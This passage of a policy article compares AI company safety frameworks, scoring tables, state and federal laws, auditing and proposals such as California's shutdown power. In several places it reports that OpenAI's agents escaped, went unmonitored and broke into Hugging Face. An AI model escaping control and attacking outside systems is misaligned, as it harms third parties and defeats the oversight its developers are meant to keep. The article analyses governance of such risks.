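| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
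| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical framework that matches the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company at the median could therefore triple its score by copying what its competitors have already written. The hypothetical framework's 54% is probably slightly too high, because the highest of twelve subjective scores will often be one that the reviewers set too high.

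Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis the weakest dimension. Its median score is a point higher than risk identification's, but even the combined framework scores only 39% on it. No company states a risk tolerance that combines probability with severity. Eight of the twelve score 10% or less for numerical thresholds on their risk indicators, and none scores more than 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a 1% limit on successful jailbreaks. So no company has published the chain from tolerance to thresholds to safeguards that Campos and colleagues propose.

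Companies do better where older industries offer a model to copy. G42 scored 90% for its formal risk management committee, and OpenAI scored the same for its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic scored 100% for stating how often it tests its models, both in months and in added computing power. But few companies adopt each other's good ideas. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%, and seven companies, including OpenAI, score 0% for internal audit.

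### What the scores can't tell

The review measures what companies write, and their practice may be better or worse. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also give credit for having a threshold without judging whether it is low enough, so a company could set one that no model will reach for ten years and still score well.

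The review uses SaferAI's own criteria, which come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on the review. A low score therefore shows that a framework is far from what SaferAI recommends. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as aspirational, and someone who doubts that methods from nuclear power suit AI might find 34% less alarming.

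SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The review discloses this, but a document written with SaferAI's help would naturally fit SaferAI's criteria better. G42 ranks third because of its governance score. Without that dimension, it would fall to fifth, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie for third, and OpenAI would move about three points ahead of Anthropic. Readers who care more about tests and safeguards than about governance should probably ignore the overall ranking and compare the scores on each dimension.

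The scores are also out of date for at least one company. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer promises to pause.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

A more recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June and companies' answers to a survey. One domain covers the tests that companies actually ran, and another covers their frameworks. Five companies appear in both assessments:

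| Company | SaferAI, overall | Institute, risk assessment | Institute, safety frameworks | Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D- | D | F |

Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's review but well behind it in the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only explicit commitments. Other assessments also count things like published safety research and model cards. Meta describes in more detail than Google DeepMind how a catastrophe could happen and how it will monitor models after release. Google DeepMind more often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

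That explains most of the difference, but the Institute's panel also preferred Google DeepMind's framework itself, even though the panel and SaferAI used the same four headings. The panel had newer documents, and Google DeepMind had by then added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework. The experts could also weigh the evidence as they liked, whereas SaferAI used fixed weights. Either difference could easily erase a one-point lead.

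The two assessments agree on more important points. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI first and say the frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a model. The Institute's panel reached this conclusion even after several companies had published fuller versions. It gave the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, largely because of the regulations they operate under, even though neither has published a framework.

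### What a higher score would show

If Google DeepMind copied the best governance provisions from its competitors and changed nothing else, its governance score would rise from 12% to 75%, and its overall score from 20% to about 36%, higher than Anthropic's. If the company actually set up the committees and audits, it might become safer, but its tests and safeguards would be the same.

SaferAI publishes suggestions for every company and criterion. These help companies that want to improve, but a company could also use them to raise its score easily by rewriting its framework, without changing what it does. A higher score would mean that outsiders had more promises to check. It would show that the company had become safer only if someone checked those promises and found that the company had kept them.

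Nobody has shown that companies with better frameworks cause less harm, and Stelling and colleagues present the link as an assumption. OpenAI had the second-best framework and still didn't notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face. One case proves little, though the review did give OpenAI only 10%, the lowest score of the twelve, for stating how securely it must contain dangerous models.

### What the law requires

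Several governments now require developers to have frameworks or to let outsiders check their work:

| Rule | What it requires | Does it say what to measure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | In part: it names risks and steps, but not the tests or the limits |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | No, developers describe their own approach |
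| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | No |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Audits | An audit duty doesn't settle this by itself |
| White House accord | Nothing binding | No |

The European rules come closest to regulating the content of a framework. Signatories must assess four named risks, set criteria for accepting each one and leave a safety margin, but they still choose the tests and the numbers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

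California mainly relies on companies' own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage risk, including risk from models they use internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's law also depends on the framework the developer writes.

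Illinois's audits could help outsiders find out whether companies keep their commitments, but auditors need a specific standard to compare a company's conduct with. If the only standard is the company's promise, in its own framework, to do "appropriate" testing, the auditor can do little more than confirm that some testing took place.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump in September. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord also left open the possibility of later regulation. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies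 allow, and that the government should set the standards and require independent audits.

### Is a vague framework safer to publish?

Under a law like California's, a vague promise often carries less legal risk for a company than a precise one. Suppose one company promises to keep successful jailbreaks below 1%, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". The first measures a rate of 1.4% in four successive tests, so a regulator might count four violations and ask for up to $4 million. The second measures 14% and has broken no clear promise, although jailbreaks succeed ten times as often.

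A few million dollars is small for companies of this size, but lawyers would still advise against making the first promise. The European rules give companies less reason to be vague, because a signatory's framework has to meet criteria the company didn't write.

Vagueness may protect companies less than they hope. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He argues that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls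 the company's safety promises deceptive and asks the court to make it give up profits from its risky practices.

If Bonta wins, a general reassurance could cost a company far more than a missed numerical target under SB 53. A win might also lead companies to hedge even more, since "we may monitor our models" is harder to call deceptive than "we monitor our models". The court hasn't decided, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

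Lawmakers could remove the advantage of being vague by setting defaults. If a company names no limit for jailbreaks, for instance, the regulator's limit would apply. Lawmakers could also reduce the fine for a company that sets a strict target, misses it and quickly reports the failure. A precise framework would then leave a company safer from prosecution than a vague one.

### Who does the checking

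Companies can check themselves through internal auditors and their boards, but this is among the weakest parts of the frameworks. More of the frameworks accept some kind of outside review. G42 commits to an external audit every year. Anthropic's old policy promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report without checking whether its conclusion was right.

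Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could see more. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them. No reader of OpenAI's framework could have known in June that nobody was monitoring the agents in ExploitGym, but an embedded evaluator at the company could have asked why.

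Companies control how much evaluators see and what they can publish. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report support part of this complaint. In SaferAI's review, all twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside findings.

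Companies have a legitimate reason for some of these limits, since a spy might steal a model's weights or training methods through anyone who has access to them. Anthropic is moving its most sensitive work onto restricted computers for this reason. But evaluators rarely need to take anything away with them, so a company can let them work on those computers and still protect its secrets. Redacting evaluators' conclusions is harder to justify on security grounds than redacting a training method.

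Evaluators also have reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories so they can keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). There are only a few frontier developers, so an auditing firm with four of them as customers would lose a quarter of its business by angering one.

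### California's plan

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would address several of these problems. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed auditors would turn these standards into tests and assess models throughout training, development and use. California had already passed laws to create a framework for such organisations and a public registry of AI auditors, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

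The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. The panel that advised Newsom also wants California to consider choosing each company's auditor itself. An auditor would then have less to fear from giving an unfavourable report, because the company couldn't hire a friendlier one next time. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would have to give regulators their findings without redactions. In a case like METR's, a regulator would then see all of the evidence, though the public might still see only part of it.

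One recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, which would help fund a public computing service. The service may be worthwhile, but the surcharge would discourage thorough audits because it would add more to their price than to the price of quick ones. A tax on computing power would raise the money without this effect.

Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and show that they can shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The company could challenge the order in court, but the order would take effect first. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed.

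A shutdown power helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. OpenAI did not link the Hugging Face break-in to its agents until a week after the attack had ended, so even a 48-hour deadline would not have stopped it. The proposed monitoring standards might have helped more than the shutdown power.

California could also limit how much computing power a company uses for automated AI research, and require companies to disclose the amount. Auditors could check this amount much more easily than they could estimate how much AI speeds up research. But if a new model does twice as much useful research with the same computing power, the company could double its automated research without exceeding the limit. The state would have to keep lowering the limit as models improved.

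None of this is law. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and thinks California may be the government best placed to act in time. The legislature returns on 7 December, Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks a court challenge threatens the plan more than an attempt by Congress to override it.

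### Proposals before Congress

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the agency missed its deadline.

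Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His case is strong for weapons that depend on secret knowledge. The bill seems much weaker on loss of control. As MeriTalk describes it, the review focuses on misuse and happens before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model OpenAI had never released.

Anthropic has also written a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models and publish safety plans, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. Evaluators would have to report certain kinds of imminent risk within 72 hours of discovering them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model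 posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A judge would protect companies from hasty or political decisions. But the department would need convincing evidence of a harm that had not yet happened, which current tests struggle to provide. A careful company that couldn't rule out that its model was dangerous might add safeguards, but if a company was unwilling to, a judge might well let it continue. In California's version, the order comes first and the court reviews it afterwards, so the company bears the consequences of uncertainty instead of the public.

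### What Anthropic's chief executive wants

Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, summarises his five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and regulators can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
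- Independent evaluators work inside companies.
- A new and much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help with research to improve future models.
- Companies may not train or deploy models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle would turn the basic promise of most frameworks into law and bind a careful company's competitors to it too. But somebody would first have to specify the thresholds. If the law uses a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", companies will argue about its meaning in court instead of in their own documents.

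Anthropic is testing the fourth principle with a 14-day wait. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of this research until its successor was ready, while a 14-day wait would keep it out for about a sixth of that time. Anthropic exempts research on security, alignment and safety once it has cleared the model for internal use. The exemption makes sense, but some research, such as work on better methods for training reliable agents, can improve both safety and capability, so an outsider should probably decide which projects qualify.

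The essay also seems to conflict with Anthropic's draft bill. Baker Botts says the bill would override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Amodei now says a federal law should mainly be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from being sued. The draft was early, so Anthropic may have changed its position since, and whether it revises the bill will be better evidence of that than the essay.

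Zvi supports most of the principles but doubts they would have much effect. He expects a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much, and points out that Anthropic already writes one framework for California and another "for real". The effect of the first two principles would therefore depend on who decides whether a report or a test is good enough.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's first essay in September on different grounds, asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A leader may benefit from rules that slow everyone down. This is a good reason to examine the details of Anthropic's bill, but it doesn't show the principles are wrong. Amodei himself says voluntary commitments aren't enough.

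Others think slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid arguments about how many days a company should wait. But it would also need a threshold, and regulators would have to recognise that a model was approaching the threshold before its developer finished building it.

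Congress is unlikely to settle these questions quickly. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making risk-based frameworks mandatory. But Trump could veto a bill, and he has resisted rules that might hold the industry back. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster.
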